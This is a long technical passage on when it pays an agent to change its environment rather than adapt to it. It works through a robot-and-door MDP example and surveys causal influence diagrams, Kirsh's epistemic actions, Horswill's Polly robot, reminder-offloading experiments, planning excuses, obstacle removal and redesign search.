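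Control can also do harm in the same network. If the agent controls the smoke but can't observe the fire, the value falls to −23.2, because the smoke is no longer evidence of whether anything is burning. This is consistent with the claim that the value of control is never negative, because that claim assumes the wizard's rule may depend on everything that influenced the variable before, and here the agent has lost the link from fire to smoke. Shachter and Heckerman give a similar example with a sales forecast. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" is worth nothing to a firm deciding how much stock to hold, whereas making the forecast more accurate could be worth as much as knowing the demand itself.

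They also require that the intervention affect other things only through the variable it targets. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for money and receives it through the death of his son. The value of controlling his wealth would have been a poor guide to the value of that wish. A software upgrade that fixes old bugs but introduces new ones also violates this condition. When an intervention has other effects, it may be worth more or less than the value of control, so the limit no longer applies.

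Records of past trips can mislead in a related way. Shachter and Heckerman compare being able to choose to pay no income tax with learning that one will pay none, which is usually bad news because it is more likely for somebody who has lost their job. Likewise, an office might find that deliveries are quicker on days when the door is open. If people leave it open mainly on quiet days, part of the time saved is due to empty corridors, and opening the door would not by itself save as much.

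### Which variables are worth controlling

All these calculations need numbers, but a diagram alone can sometimes show that controlling a variable is worth nothing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams for this. Arrows run from causes to effects, and separate kinds of node represent decisions, the agent's utility (what it is trying to maximise), and everything else. The method covers problems with a single decision, but choosing a whole policy for an MDP can count as one decision.

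The first step of their test is to delete every arrow into the decision from an observation that tells the agent nothing relevant beyond what it already sees. The second is to look for a path of arrows from the variable to the utility. If there is no path, controlling the variable is worth nothing, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. If there is a path, control is valuable for some probabilities and rewards consistent with the diagram, but not necessarily for the actual ones. A path from the door to the robot's arrival time therefore shows only that controlling the door might be valuable. If the door could open only a quarter of the way, the path would still exist, but control would be worth nothing.

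Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to maximise clicks. The user's original opinions affect the clicks, so controlling them could be valuable, but the system cannot change what the user thought before it showed anything. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used a broader notion of incentive that applied whether or not the agent could affect the variable. Everitt and colleagues add a narrower one, the instrumental control incentive, which requires a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. The opinions that the user forms after reading the posts lie on such a path, so the system may have reason to influence them.

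Like the recommender with the user's original opinions, the robot at the shut door would benefit from a change it cannot make. The diagram has a path from the door to the robot's reward but none from its five movements to the door. If the robot can message the user, the diagram gains an arrow from its decision to the door, and the robot has a reason to give up as much as 1.71 points to ask for the door to be opened.

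## Changes that make a task easier to think through

So far, we have ignored the computation that the robot at the shut door needs to find its best policy. The rule that compares J(θ) − C(θ) across configurations includes a term for changing the environment, but not for working out what to do there. Yet most of the effort of counting a heap of coins goes into keeping track of what has been counted, and a robot that steers by camera may need far more computation to find the clear floor than to turn its wheels.

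To include this effort, let K(θ, π) be what it costs the agent to find policy π and carry it out in configuration θ, counting computation, memory, attention and practice. The agent then wants the policy with the largest V(θ, π) − K(θ, π), which may not be the one with the highest value, and the score of a configuration becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\big\{V(\theta,\pi)-K(\theta,\pi)\big\}-C(\theta)$$

If thinking uses no points, this is again J(θ) − C(θ). If it does use points, a change can be worth making even if every policy scores the same as before. Suppose the door stays shut and the robot plans its route afresh on each trip, which uses 0.5 points. With a line painted on the floor through X1 and X2, finding its way would use only 0.1. The line opens no new route, so the journey itself is still worth −2.71, but the robot saves 0.4 points a trip. If painting the line uses 6 points, the savings cover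 that after 15 trips, ignoring any discount between trips.

Strictly, painting the line is not a world change as defined earlier, because "right" from A leads to X1 with or without it. A modeller could count it as one by treating mental steps as actions, so that the line raises the chance that "work out the next move" gives the correct answer. It is usually simpler to leave the physical model unchanged and record the saving in K.

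The same term can count against a change. Suppose a robot that learns by trial and error loses 2 points in failed attempts before it finds the way through the open door. The shorter route gains only 1.71 points, so opening the door for a single trip leaves the robot worse off, even if the user opens it and the robot loses no points for that.

### The same moves with less thought

Kirsh calls an environment cognitively congenial to the extent that a task in it needs few and cheap mental operations. He separates improvements of this kind from changes to the structure of a task, which alter the available routes to its goal. His clearest example, which he credits to Herbert Simon, is a pair of games. In the game of 15, two players take turns to pick a card from nine cards numbered 1 to 9, and the first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. Now arrange the cards in a magic square:

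$$\begin{matrix}4&9&2\\3&5&7\\8&1&6\end{matrix}$$

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three cards does. So picking a card is equivalent to marking a square in tic-tac-toe, and the two games have matching positions, moves and wins. Any model that leaves out thinking must therefore assign them the same value. Yet tic-tac-toe is trivial and the game of 15 is not, because a tic-tac-toe player can see threats that a player of the other game has to find by addition. Kirsh suggests a version in which one player turns cards over on the square and the other removes them. He judges it easier than the game of 15 but harder than tic-tac-toe.

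Small rearrangements can have large effects on accuracy. Kirsh describes an experiment in which people counted 30 coins of mixed value. When they could not touch or point at the coins, they gave the wrong answer more than half the time. Pointing cut the error rate to about 35 per cent, and moving the coins freely cut it to about 20 per cent. In a pilot study, people looked for the longest of 20 scattered sticks. They took over 55 per cent longer and made more than three times as many errors when they could not point, touch or rearrange than when they could handle the sticks as they liked.

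Kirsh does not give the number of participants in either experiment, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. The stick experiment also combines two benefits. A pile of rejects saves the searcher from remembering which sticks they have checked, and holding two sticks side by side makes it easier to see which is longer. One efficient method is to grasp the three or four longest-looking sticks and push their ends against the table to line them up, so that the longest pokes out and the searcher has very little left to work out.

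Kirsh uses the term "epistemic actions", from his work with Paul Maglio, for physical actions that people take to help themselves think. The best-known example comes from the video game Tetris, where players often turn a falling piece on the screen to see how it would fit, instead of imagining the turn. This makes sense when pressing a key is quicker or more reliable than rotating the piece mentally, even if some turns bring the piece no closer to its final position.

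A person can also restore a situation that they already know how to handle. Kirsh gave an 18-month-old child a wooden puzzle that she had already completed twice, but this time upside down. She tried the first piece in two wrong places before finding the right one. Then she turned the board the right way up and quickly placed the remaining pieces. In Kirsh's interpretation, turning the board let her use the policy she had already learned instead of working out a new one, even though it brought no piece closer to its slot. This interpretation is natural, but it rests on one observation of one child.

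Card players sort their hands to record which combinations they are aiming for. The order saves them from having to remember the plan, though it does not affect which plays are legal. They re-sort throughout the game as the plan changes.

### A simpler machine in a more orderly world

A designer can also leave out machinery that the agent would otherwise need. Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* shows how to identify which features of the surroundings make this possible. He built Polly, a mobile robot that gave simple tours of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. To avoid obstacles, Polly had to turn towards the side with more clear floor. A common way for a robot to find clear floor is to use two cameras. It matches features between the two images, calculates distances from how far each feature has shifted, and works out which parts of the floor have something on them.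 The matching takes a lot of computation, and it fails on a carpet that looks plain from a distance, because there is nothing to match.

Polly used the plain carpet to find clear floor. Its program started at the bottom of a single image, moved up each column of pixels until it reached visible texture, and marked everything below as floor. A taller marked column meant more clear floor in that direction. Polly only had to compare one side with the other, so it did not need distances in metres. The program could run in real time on a cheap personal computer.

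The simpler method relies on two facts about the laboratory. Objects rest on a flat floor, so those farther away appear higher in the image. The carpet also lacks the texture that objects have. Horswill calls two mechanisms conditionally equivalent under a constraint if they produce equivalent behaviour in every environment that satisfies it. A mechanism's habitat, *H*, is the set of environments in which it works. Suppose a designer gets from a general mechanism *g* to a specialised one *s* by a series of replacements, where the replacement at step *i* is valid in the set of environments *Eᵢ*. Then

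$$H_s\supseteq H_g\cap E_1\cap E_2\cap\dots\cap E_n$$

The specialised mechanism works wherever the general one does, provided all the constraints hold. It may also work in some other places. Listing the constraints separately shows what would go wrong in a new building. A patterned carpet would make the texture test fail, but the robot could still judge distance by height in the image if it had another way to recognise the floor, such as colour.

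Horswill applies the same method to route planning. A general planner would search through all the positions and orientations the robot could take. But Polly spent nearly all its time in corridors and had real choices only where they met, so it only needed to plan over the intersections. These formed a four-by-two grid, which made even that planning unnecessary. If the goal was to the north, Polly could go north at the next suitable turning, and likewise for the other directions. It also did not need to store its current direction in memory, because it was already pointing that way.

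| Feature of the building or robot | What Polly could do without |
|---|---|
| Objects rest on a flat floor | Measuring distance with two cameras |
| The carpet is plain and objects have texture | A general obstacle detector |
| The free space is a network of corridors | Planning over every position |
| The corridors form a grid | Planning a route between intersections |
| The robot points the way it is going | A separate memory for its current direction |

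The route-planning results assume that the robot starts at one intersection and travels to another. Routes that start or end at an office in the middle of a corridor would need some further arrangement.

Horswill analyses buildings as he finds them and sets aside the question of when specialisation is a good idea. But his analysis also implies how much it is worth to enforce a constraint. If the constraint lets a designer replace *g* with *s* without changing the behaviour, V stays the same, so enforcing it is worth the difference in K between the two mechanisms. An office about to replace its carpet could choose a plain one and save the cost of a second camera on every robot.

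Enforcing a constraint at the robot's door would also improve its journeys. Suppose the door is open on four days in five, and the robot has a camera that shows whether it is open. Using the camera takes 0.1 points off each trip's score, so the robot averages −1.34 before this deduction and −1.44 after it. If the user guarantees that the door will be open, the robot can go straight down without the camera and score −1. The guarantee adds 0.44 points a trip, 0.34 from shorter journeys and 0.10 from not using the camera.

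The guarantee may fail. A robot that can only keep trying "down" loses ten points on a day when the door is shut, whereas a robot with a camera loses 2.71 on the journey. The robot without a camera therefore does worse if the door is shut on more than about one day in 73. If it can go round after one failed attempt, it loses only 3.44 on a bad day and does better than the robot with a camera unless the door is shut on more than about one day in seven. So a designer who relies on a constraint should first remove the machinery that uses the most resources, and keep any fallback that uses few.

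A general mechanism may also depend on hidden constraints. Horswill notes that the two-camera system can handle plain carpet only if it fills in a flat surface wherever it finds no texture. This assumption is right for office floors, but it could make the system miss a cliff with a textureless surface. He treats the constraints built into an agent as partial theories of its environment that its designers need to test. Enforcing a constraint reduces guesswork, since whoever maintains the building can keep the constraint true, but the designer still has to know which constraints the agent needs.

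### Keeping old plans usable

Instead of following a painted line, the robot could store its route to avoid replanning. It would then incur the planning penalty of 0.5 only once and could reuse the route as long as the building stayed the same. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) observe that researchers studying learning from experience assume agents exploit regularities they find in the world. An agent that stays in one environment for a long time can also create and maintain those regularities.

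Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already considered how an agent might impose order on its surroundings to make its learning more effective. He set out several classes of stability, strategies for increasing each, and their trade-offs. Kirsh describes a household version of the argument from Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995), in *The Stabilization of Environments*. People usually keep glasses, crockery and cutlery in particular cupboards and drawers, so a cook who needs a glass does not have to search the kitchen. But objects tend to scatter, so a plan that relies on finding a glass in the cupboard will eventually fail unless the cook, someone else in the household or some automatic mechanism puts the glasses back.

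Returning a glass to its usual place takes effort now but saves a search later. The saving may be small for one glass, but keeping glasses in a fixed place simplifies every plan that involves a glass, for everyone who uses the kitchen. Similarly, keeping the corridors clear helps the robot follow its stored route and helps any other robots in the building follow theirs.

Kirsh adds that routine maintenance helps a skilled agent by making unfamiliar cases rarer. With practice, an agent gets faster at the cases it meets and can handle more of them. But it may still mistake an unfamiliar case for a familiar one and do the wrong thing, or may have to stop and reason. When such cases are rarer, the agent has to think less often and can concentrate its practice on situations that will come up again.

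Stability also makes improvements harder to justify. If everyone knows where the glasses are, moving them to a better cupboard means everyone has to learn the new place. Suppose the move saves one second each time somebody needs a glass, but four people each waste a total of one minute going to the old cupboard. The household recovers the lost time only after 240 uses. A stable environment can therefore be worth leaving alone even when a slightly different one would have been better from the start. In a new kitchen, where nobody has learned where the glasses are, the better cupboard would be the right choice.

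### Memory or a reminder

Even when such changes would help, people may not make them. Reminders offer a way to study whether they do. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on "intention offloading", which means creating a cue in the environment that will prompt a person to do something later, such as a phone alert or an object left by the front door for the next morning.

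The experiments use a computer task in which participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in numerical order. A few circles have to go to another side instead. For example, an instruction at the start might ask the participant to drag circle 3 to the top. Participants can try to remember this while they deal with circles 1 and 2, or they can immediately move circle 3 close to the top edge as a reminder. In an early version with ten circles, people set more reminders when they had three instructions to remember than when they had one, and more when arithmetic questions interrupted them. They also did worse from memory alone in those conditions. So people used more reminders when they needed them more, but this does not show whether they used the right number.

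*Optimal Use of Reminders* (Gilbert, Bird and colleagues, 2020) used a task in which participants earn ten points for each item they remember unaided, or fewer if they use reminders. The smaller amount ranges from one to nine points, according to *Intention offloading* (2024). The task is too hard to do by memory alone. The version in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* (2022) has 25 circles, with up to six visible at a time and a new one appearing whenever a circle leaves the box. Participants have to use memory on some trials and reminders on others, so the researchers can measure each person's accuracy with each.

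Let *a* be a person's accuracy from memory and *b* their accuracy with reminders. If reminders pay *r* points per item, they earn *rb* on average, compared with 10*a* from memory. The two are equal at the optimal switching point:

$$r^*=\frac{10a}{b}$$

A person who remembers 55 per cent of items unaided and all of them with reminders has an optimal switching point of 5.5. They should rely on memory when each item remembered with a reminder earns five points, and set reminders when it earns six. Their actual switching point is the value at which they show no preference between the two. If it is lower than the optimal one, they are giving up points to have reminders. For example, if this person accepts reminders at four points, they lose 1.5 points per item on average.

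The 2022 review by Gilbert and colleagues, citing five papers including the one from 2020, reports that participants consistently set reminders on more trials than would maximise their points. The comparison uses each person's own accuracy, so the result does not simply reflect people with poor memories needing more help. The review also reports that individual differences in the size of this bias towards reminders are stable over time.

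*Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle* (2025), a study of brain connections and reminder use, measured the same two switching points. On average, participants were about 60 per cent accurate from memory and 96 per cent accurate with reminders, which implies an optimal switching point of about 6.3. Their average confidence matched their performance in both conditions, so the group did not generally underrate its memory.

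People often underestimate how many intentions they will remember, according to the review, and these beliefs affect their choices. In one experiment it describes, participants' confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (−0.01) but still predicted how often they set reminders. An agent can therefore know exactly what a change to its surroundings would do and still misjudge how useful the change is, because it misjudges its own abilities.

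However, setting more reminders than the points justify is not necessarily a mistake, because remembering also takes effort, which is not included in the optimal switching point. If trying to remember an item takes more effort than setting a reminder, and the difference is worth *e* points, the best switching point falls to (10*a* − *e*)/*b*. The person who accepts reminders at four points is then choosing correctly if *e* is 1.5. K corrects the robot's score in the same way. The review considers effort avoidance as one cause of reminder setting, alongside people's judgements of their own memory and a tendency to stick with a strategy once adopted. Of these, only effort avoidance would justify accepting fewer points.

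Relying on reminders may also have a drawback outside the experiment. Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, reports on research suggesting that people who rely on reminders have less opportunity to learn to remember unaided. If so, each reminder saves effort now but may leave the person more dependent on reminders later, which strengthens the case for practising remembering without them when little is at stake.

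### Too many reminders and too few repairs

People in these experiments were too ready to use external aids, but MacIver argues in *Refusing to Learn* that people do too little to change their homes. A home and the person living in it can each change to suit the other, and whichever is easier to change, usually the person, will change more. Moving furniture or fixing a fault takes work, while stepping around clutter or learning a workaround seems easy. MacIver compares this with John Regehr's observation that software developers may not notice bugs in their own programs because they have learned to avoid triggering them.

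This explains why people usually change their behaviour rather than their surroundings, but it doesn't show that they do so too often. If walking around a box takes less effort than moving it, it makes sense to walk around it. MacIver's argument also depends on the claim that a learned workaround keeps causing stress or annoyance after the person has stopped noticing the problem. K then stays above zero, but the person no longer takes it into account. A workaround that uses 0.1 points a day seems trivial compared with a repair that uses ten, but the totals are equal after 100 days. MacIver offers no measurements, so it's unclear how often people make this mistake.

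The two claims are compatible because neither is a general statement about how readily people change their surroundings. In the experiments, participants are offered a reminder on every choice trial, told its price, and rewarded for the result almost at once. At home, nobody prompts a person to choose between living with a dripping tap and repairing it. The repair also takes all its effort and expense at the start, while the benefit is spread over months, and by then the person may have stopped noticing the drip. People could easily use too many aids that take little effort and help immediately, yet make too few lasting repairs.

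A preference for avoiding effort now could produce both patterns, since reminders save people the effort of remembering and workarounds save them the effort of making repairs. Testing this would require offering the same people both kinds of choice, with the effort involved in every workaround and repair known in advance.

MacIver suggests treating the need for a new workaround as a signal to fix whatever made it necessary. Following this rule literally would lead to some repairs that take more effort than they save, so it works better as a prompt to calculate whether a repair is worthwhile. For the robot at the shut door, the prompt could be a running total of the points it has lost to detours. At 1.71 points a trip, the total passes ten on the sixth trip, though by then the robot may be following the long route without any planning.

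## Finding changes worth considering

A running total of points lost to detours can prompt the robot's owner to look for a repair, but it doesn't identify one. The transition probabilities don't either, because they are the same for a shut door as for a solid wall. To list the possible changes, an agent needs to know which features of the world somebody could alter, and an ordinary MDP doesn't include that information.

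For one kind of change, the list is easy to draw up. Suppose a floor plan shows which barriers are doors, and the robot wants to know which single door would shorten its route. It counts the steps from A to every cell and from every cell to B. If a door joins cell *u* to cell *v*, the shortest route through it takes

$$d(A,u)+1+d(v,B)$$

steps, where *d* is the number of steps between two cells. The door is a candidate if this is fewer than the present shortest route takes. For the door between A and B the total is 0 + 1 + 0, or one step instead of three. Two rounds of counting are enough to assess every door in the building. But this method misses doors that help only in combination, such as a pair at either end of a lobby, and it can never suggest anything except a door.

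### Kirsh's four kinds of change

Kirsh offers a broader set of prompts. He identifies four ways to change a task's graph: removing starting states, changing the available actions, changing their consequences and adding choice points.

Chess players remove starting states by choosing their opponents. The rules are the same for everyone, but players prefer opponents of about their own rank, so novices never face the positions that only an expert could put them in. Kirsh also cites simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or cheat. Players did better on average when they could sit out a round.

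A tray alters the available actions by letting a person pick up several objects at once. Kirsh's example of altered consequences is his own drive home from the university. The highway is normally faster than the coastal road, but at rush hour it often jams where another highway joins it. A detour of a few minutes lets him see the junction and pick the faster road, which saves time on average. The detour only provides information, like the camera that shows the robot whether the door is open, and changes nothing about either road.

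A chimpanzee that picks up a rock hammer adds choice points, because it can now crack harder nuts and has a reason to sort nuts into those that need the hammer, those that don't and those that nothing will crack. The hammer also gives the chimpanzee a new action, so the four kinds of change overlap.

For the robot at the shut door, these prompts suggest moving its charging station to B's side, giving it a remote control for the door, wedging the door open, or putting up a shelf near the station for the user to leave the package on. Only the wedge directly fits the definition of a world change. The remote control and the shelf also fit if the modeller includes from the start every action and state that might become available.

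The prompts help generate ideas, but they don't depend on the robot's goal, and the list they produce has no natural end. Planning researchers have avoided both problems by working backward from the goal.

### Excuses for a missing plan

If a household robot is told to tidy the kitchen table while the kitchen door is locked, its planner will find no plan. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) developed a way for such a robot to find an "excuse", a small change to the starting facts that would make a plan possible. They had worked on a real household robot whose vision system often failed to detect objects it needed, and they wanted the robot to tell its user what was wrong.

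An excuse here can change only the starting facts, including which objects exist. It can't change the goal, because dropping part of the goal would not usually count as an explanation. It can't change the robot's actions either, because there are far more ways to alter those than to alter the facts. Facts that could themselves bring about the goal are also off limits. Otherwise, if a robot couldn't reach a room, the easiest excuse would be that it didn't start there.

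Their main example has three rooms. The robot is in room 0 and has to reach room 1. Room 0 has one locked door to room 1 and another to room 2. The key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. The robot could reach room 1 if either door were unlocked, because from room 2 it could fetch the key to room 1. It could also get there if either key were in room 0.

Göbelbecker and colleagues call an excuse acceptable if it contains no superfluous change. Putting both keys in room 0 is not acceptable, because one would be enough. A good excuse must also have no deeper explanation. An unlocked door to room 1 is not a good excuse, because the robot could unlock that door itself if the door to room 2 were open. Sometimes two excuses explain each other. The robot could unlock room 2 if it had the key, and could eventually get that key if room 2 were unlocked. Both excuses then count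 as good. A perfect excuse is a good excuse with the lowest total weight, where each altered fact has a weight.

The preference for deeper explanations suits a robot that has to account for its failure, but it can lead to poor choices about what to change. If room 2 is unlocked, the robot must enter it, pick up the key, come back, unlock room 1 and go in. If each action loses one point and the discount factor is 0.9, those five actions lose 4.10 points. If room 1 is unlocked instead, the robot loses one point. Unlocking room 1 is not a good excuse, but if a user can unlock either door equally easily, it is the better change by 3.10 points.

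To find excuses, Göbelbecker and colleagues add special actions that change facts. The planner can use these only before its first ordinary action. An ordinary cost-minimising planner can then solve the enlarged task. This is much like adding a starting state to turn a configurable MDP into an ordinary one. They limit the number of special actions by tracing which facts the goal depends on and concentrating on those the robot's own actions can't change, such as the state of a door it can't open. If the planner's answer still includes a fact the robot could have changed itself, the program makes that fact part of a new goal and searches again, until it finds no further excuse or begins to repeat itself.

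They also penalise rewriting a fact so heavily that no saving in plan length could justify it. The planner therefore minimises changes first and uses plan length only to break ties. An agent that follows the rule J(θ) − C(θ) should remove this weighting and measure changes and plan length in the same unit, since a second change may be worth making if it saves a long walk.

A more basic problem is that the method doesn't apply to the robot at the shut door, because excuses are defined only for tasks that have no plan, and this robot can go round by X1 and X2. Its owner could still use the method by making the goal harder. If the robot had to reach B within two steps, for example, opening the door would be an excuse.

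For their tests, Göbelbecker and colleagues took tasks from planning competitions and deleted facts or objects until no plan existed. They compared a quick search with an optimal one, which guarantees the lowest-penalty solution to the enlarged planning task, and gave each 30 minutes. Altering a fact carried a penalty of 1, and filling in a missing one carried a penalty of 0.5. On most tasks the quick search found an excuse within seconds. In one delivery problem with four rounds of deletions, it found an excuse with a penalty of 5.5 in about one second, while the optimal search took 29 minutes to find one with a penalty of 4.5. On larger delivery problems the optimal search ran out of time. Excuses also took longer to find in a storage problem where the planner could change facts it would normally treat as fixed.

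If an excuse may add any number of new objects, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an excuse exists. With a reasonable limit on that number, finding an excuse is in the same complexity class as ordinary planning.

### Clearing a path

A fact such as "locked" can describe a door, but a robot that has to squeeze between chairs needs a method that handles shapes and positions. The minimum constraint removal problem is to find the smallest set of obstacles whose removal would leave a free path or, equivalently, the path that crosses the fewest obstacles. *A Simple, but NP-Hard, Motion Planning Problem* gives doors as an example of obstacles that a robot can cross at a penalty, and proves that the problem is NP-hard even for a robot moving in a plane.

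Finding a shortest path is easy, but this problem is hard because one obstacle can block a path in several places and needs to be removed only once. Suppose a robot can reach the middle of a room by removing either a chair or two long tables. Both tables also extend across the far half of the room, where the robot can't avoid them. A method that keeps only the route to the middle with the fewest removals will remove the chair and then both tables, for a total of three removals. Removing the tables at the start would have been enough. The search must therefore record which obstacles it has removed on the way to each place, and the number of possible sets doubles with each additional obstacle.

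The robot may also not need to remove an obstacle completely. *Minimum Constraint Displacement Motion Planning* (Hauser, 2013) presents a planner that searches for the smallest total displacement that makes a path feasible, so a cabinet can stay in the room if moving it a few centimetres is enough. The planner builds possible paths from sampled positions, picks small groups of obstacles that might improve on the best solution so far, and refines their placement. Its solution approaches the best possible one the longer it runs. Hauser demonstrated it on problems with up to one hundred obstacles.

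Neither the number of obstacles moved nor the total distance they move necessarily reflects the effort a change takes. Moving three chairs may be easier than moving one cabinet, and pushing a piano even ten centimetres may be hard. Weighting each obstacle by the effort of moving it would help. Like excuses, both problems also deal only with whether the agent can reach its goal, not with how good the route is. On the four-cell map they would leave the door shut, because the agent can take the long way round without removing or displacing anything.

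In navigation among movable obstacles, which Stilman and Kuffner worked on in 2005, the robot has to move the obstacles itself. It must be able to reach each obstacle, grip it and put it somewhere that doesn't block the rest of the route. The order matters too, since a chair pushed ahead into a narrow passage may become impossible to get past. The state must also include the obstacles' positions, which makes the state space much larger. Ten chairs with 100 possible positions each have up to 10²⁰ arrangements. A person who can lift the chairs out of the room would spare the robot most of this planning.

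### Searching over redesigns

An agent that has a workable plan, but whose actions sometimes fail, needs a method that compares expected rewards. *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2017) describes one. The method takes an MDP, a list of permitted modifications and a budget, and searches for the sequence of modifications that gives the agent's best policy the highest expected reward. "Equi-reward" means that the designer and the agent share the same objective. In the paper's example, the designer prepares a living room for a cleaning robot by moving furniture or by laying high-friction tiles where the robot tends to slip.

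The search is over sequences because some modifications depend on others. A docking station, for instance, needs a power outlet. With 20 possible modifications, none used twice, and a budget of three, there are 7,241 sequences, including the one that changes nothing. Even if order doesn't matter, there are 1,351 sets. An exhaustive search has to solve an MDP for each.

Their alternative, Best First Design, keeps a list of partial designs, each with an estimate of the highest value the agent could reach if the designer made those modifications and any others the budget allowed. The search repeatedly takes the design with the highest estimate, calculates the exact value of stopping there, and adds that value to the list, along with an estimate for each way of extending the design. It ends when the highest number on the list is an exact value.

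Suppose the passage from X1 to X2 is slippery again, which puts the robot's value from A at −3.37. Its owner may open the door, dry the floor or move a pot plant that is in nobody's way, but has time for only one of these. A quick estimate comes from pretending that the robot never slips:

| Change | Estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Dry the floor | −2.71 | −2.71 |
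| Move the plant | −2.71 | −3.37 |

The search first calculates a value of −3.37 for leaving the environment unchanged. It then evaluates the door change, which has the highest estimate, and finds that its exact value is −1. It can stop there without solving the MDPs for the other two changes, since neither change could be worth more than −2.71.

This reasoning depends on the estimates being optimistic, meaning never lower than the true values. When an exact value reaches the top of the list, no remaining design has a higher estimate, so none can have a higher true value. If the estimate for opening the door had been too low, say −3, the search would have checked the floor and the plant first. It would then have stopped with a dry floor and a value of −2.71, and the robot would have lost 1.71 points on the trip. An estimate that is too high only wastes time, as the one for the plant might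 have done.

Assuming that actions never go wrong is one of several simplifications that keep the estimates optimistic. Keren and colleagues use a budget instead of subtracting costs, but the search also works for J(θ) − C(θ) if it subtracts the cost of the modifications chosen so far from each estimate. The estimates remain optimistic as long as further modifications can't reduce the total cost.

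Keren and colleagues tested the approach on standard problems from planning competitions and on the cleaning robot. The permitted modifications included adding spare tyres along a road, or making a robot less likely to drop a block. For four of the problems, the expected cost of the task fell by these percentages:

| Problem | One modification | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box World (deliveries by truck) | 28 | 42 | 44 |
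| Blocks World | 21 | 24 | 24 |
| Exploding Blocks World | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Triangle Tire (driving with a risk of flat tyres) | 44 | 51 | 54 |

The first modification brought most of the benefit, as it did with the doors in the ten-cell corridor. The columns are not strictly comparable, however, because fewer instances were solvable with larger budgets. In Triangle Tire the number fell from nine to six. The new techniques needed up to 30 per cent less computation than exhaustive search, a smaller gain than the improvement in the task.

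Much of the remaining effort goes into estimating the value of modifications that make no difference. *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to reduce this effort by estimating many modifications at once. The method divides the room into zones and calculates what the robot would gain if all the furniture in a zone disappeared. That gain is the estimate for removing any single piece in the zone. With 40 pieces of furniture in four zones, the first round of the search needs four calculations instead of 40. If clearing a whole zone would barely help, the search can leave its furniture until last.

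The shortcut keeps its guarantee if no modification can make the agent worse off and the order of modifications doesn't matter. Both conditions hold when every modification only adds actions, since an agent with a good policy can ignore an action it doesn't want. Clearing furniture usually only adds actions. Opening a door that swings out across the way from A to X1 also blocks that route, so an estimate based on opening every door in a zone could be too low for one of those doors. Keren and colleagues compared the shortcut with their earlier estimates on several problems that meet the conditions, and report a benefit.

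### What each method leaves to the modeller

| Method | What it needs to know | What it optimises | Does it handle chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses | Facts, actions, goal and the price of altering each fact | Lowest cost of altered facts | No |
| Constraint removal | Where the obstacles are | Fewest obstacles removed | Not in its basic form |
| Constraint displacement | Obstacles and how they can move | Least displacement | Not in its basic form |
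| Navigation among movable obstacles | Also what the robot can reach and shift | Usually the robot's own effort | Not in its basic form |
| Redesign search | An MDP, permitted modifications and a budget | Highest expected reward | Yes |

Redesign search comes closest to the rule for deciding whether a change is worth making, but someone has to supply the list of modifications. Excuse search can help to write that list because it uses the goal to identify which facts matter. An office could use excuse search to find promising changes and redesign search to choose among them. The office would need to keep the excuses that fail the test for good ones, such as the unlocked door to room 1, because these can be the best changes.

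Even then, the search can only find changes to things the modeller has described as changeable. If the floor plan shows the door between A and B as a wall, none of these methods will turn up the option of opening it. The robot's owner might notice the mistake by comparing the plan with the building or asking the people who work there.

A list also can't include every position of a door that can be partly open. Silva and colleagues avoid this problem by using gradients, which show whether opening the door slightly further would raise the score.

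## Choosing the world and the policy together

The gradient shows how J(θ) changes as the door opens, where J(θ) assumes the best policy for each door position. This makes it risky to choose either the door position or the policy first. The robot's best route while the door is shut never uses the door, so an owner who chooses the door's position to suit that route will leave it shut. Each choice is the best response to the other, so the owner and the robot could take turns revising their choices forever without improving on −2.71.

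The best change to the environment also depends on which policies the agent can follow. Suppose the passage from X1 to X2 is slippery, and the owner has time either to dry the floor or to open a door, but not both. A robot that can take any route gains more from the open door. But if the robot can only follow a painted line through X1 and X2, it can't use the door, so the owner should dry the floor.

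### Following the gradient

Silva and colleagues search for a good configuration with an algorithm they call P-iteration:

1. Pick a configuration θ at random.
2. Solve the MDP for that configuration to find its best policy.
3. Hold the policy fixed and calculate the gradient of J(θ) − C(θ).
4. Move θ a small step in that direction. If this takes θ outside the permitted range, project it back, for example by resetting a door opening of 1.02 to 1.
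5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until θ barely moves, and record the score.
6. Restart from another random configuration, and at the end keep the best result, or the original world if nothing beats it.

For step 3, let μ₀ be the probabilities of starting in each state, *v* the values of the states, and *P*θ^π the probabilities of moving between states in configuration θ under the fixed policy π. The gradient of J is

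$$\nabla_\theta J=\gamma\,\mu_0\,(I-\gamma P_\theta^{\pi})^{-1}\,(\nabla_\theta P_\theta^{\pi})\,v$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The formula is easier to read when θ is a single number that moves probability from one outcome to another. Suppose that raising θ makes action *a* in state *x* more likely to lead to *y* and less likely to lead to *z*. Then, as Silva, Farina and colleagues show,

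$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\gamma\,\pi(a\mid x)\,m(x)\,\big[v(y)-v(z)\big]$$

Here *m*(*x*) is the expected number of visits to *x*, with later visits discounted, and π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* there. For the door, *x* is A, *a* is "down", *y* is B and *z* is also A. When the door is half open, the discounted number of visits to A is 1.82, and B is worth 1.82 points more than A. The gradient is therefore 0.9 × 1.82 × 1.82, or about 3 points per unit of opening.

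When the door is less than about 0.3 open, the best policy never tries "down" at A, so π(*a* | *x*) is zero and the whole product is zero, however much better B is than A. If the objective also penalizes opening the door, that penalty provides the only slope, and the algorithm shuts the door.

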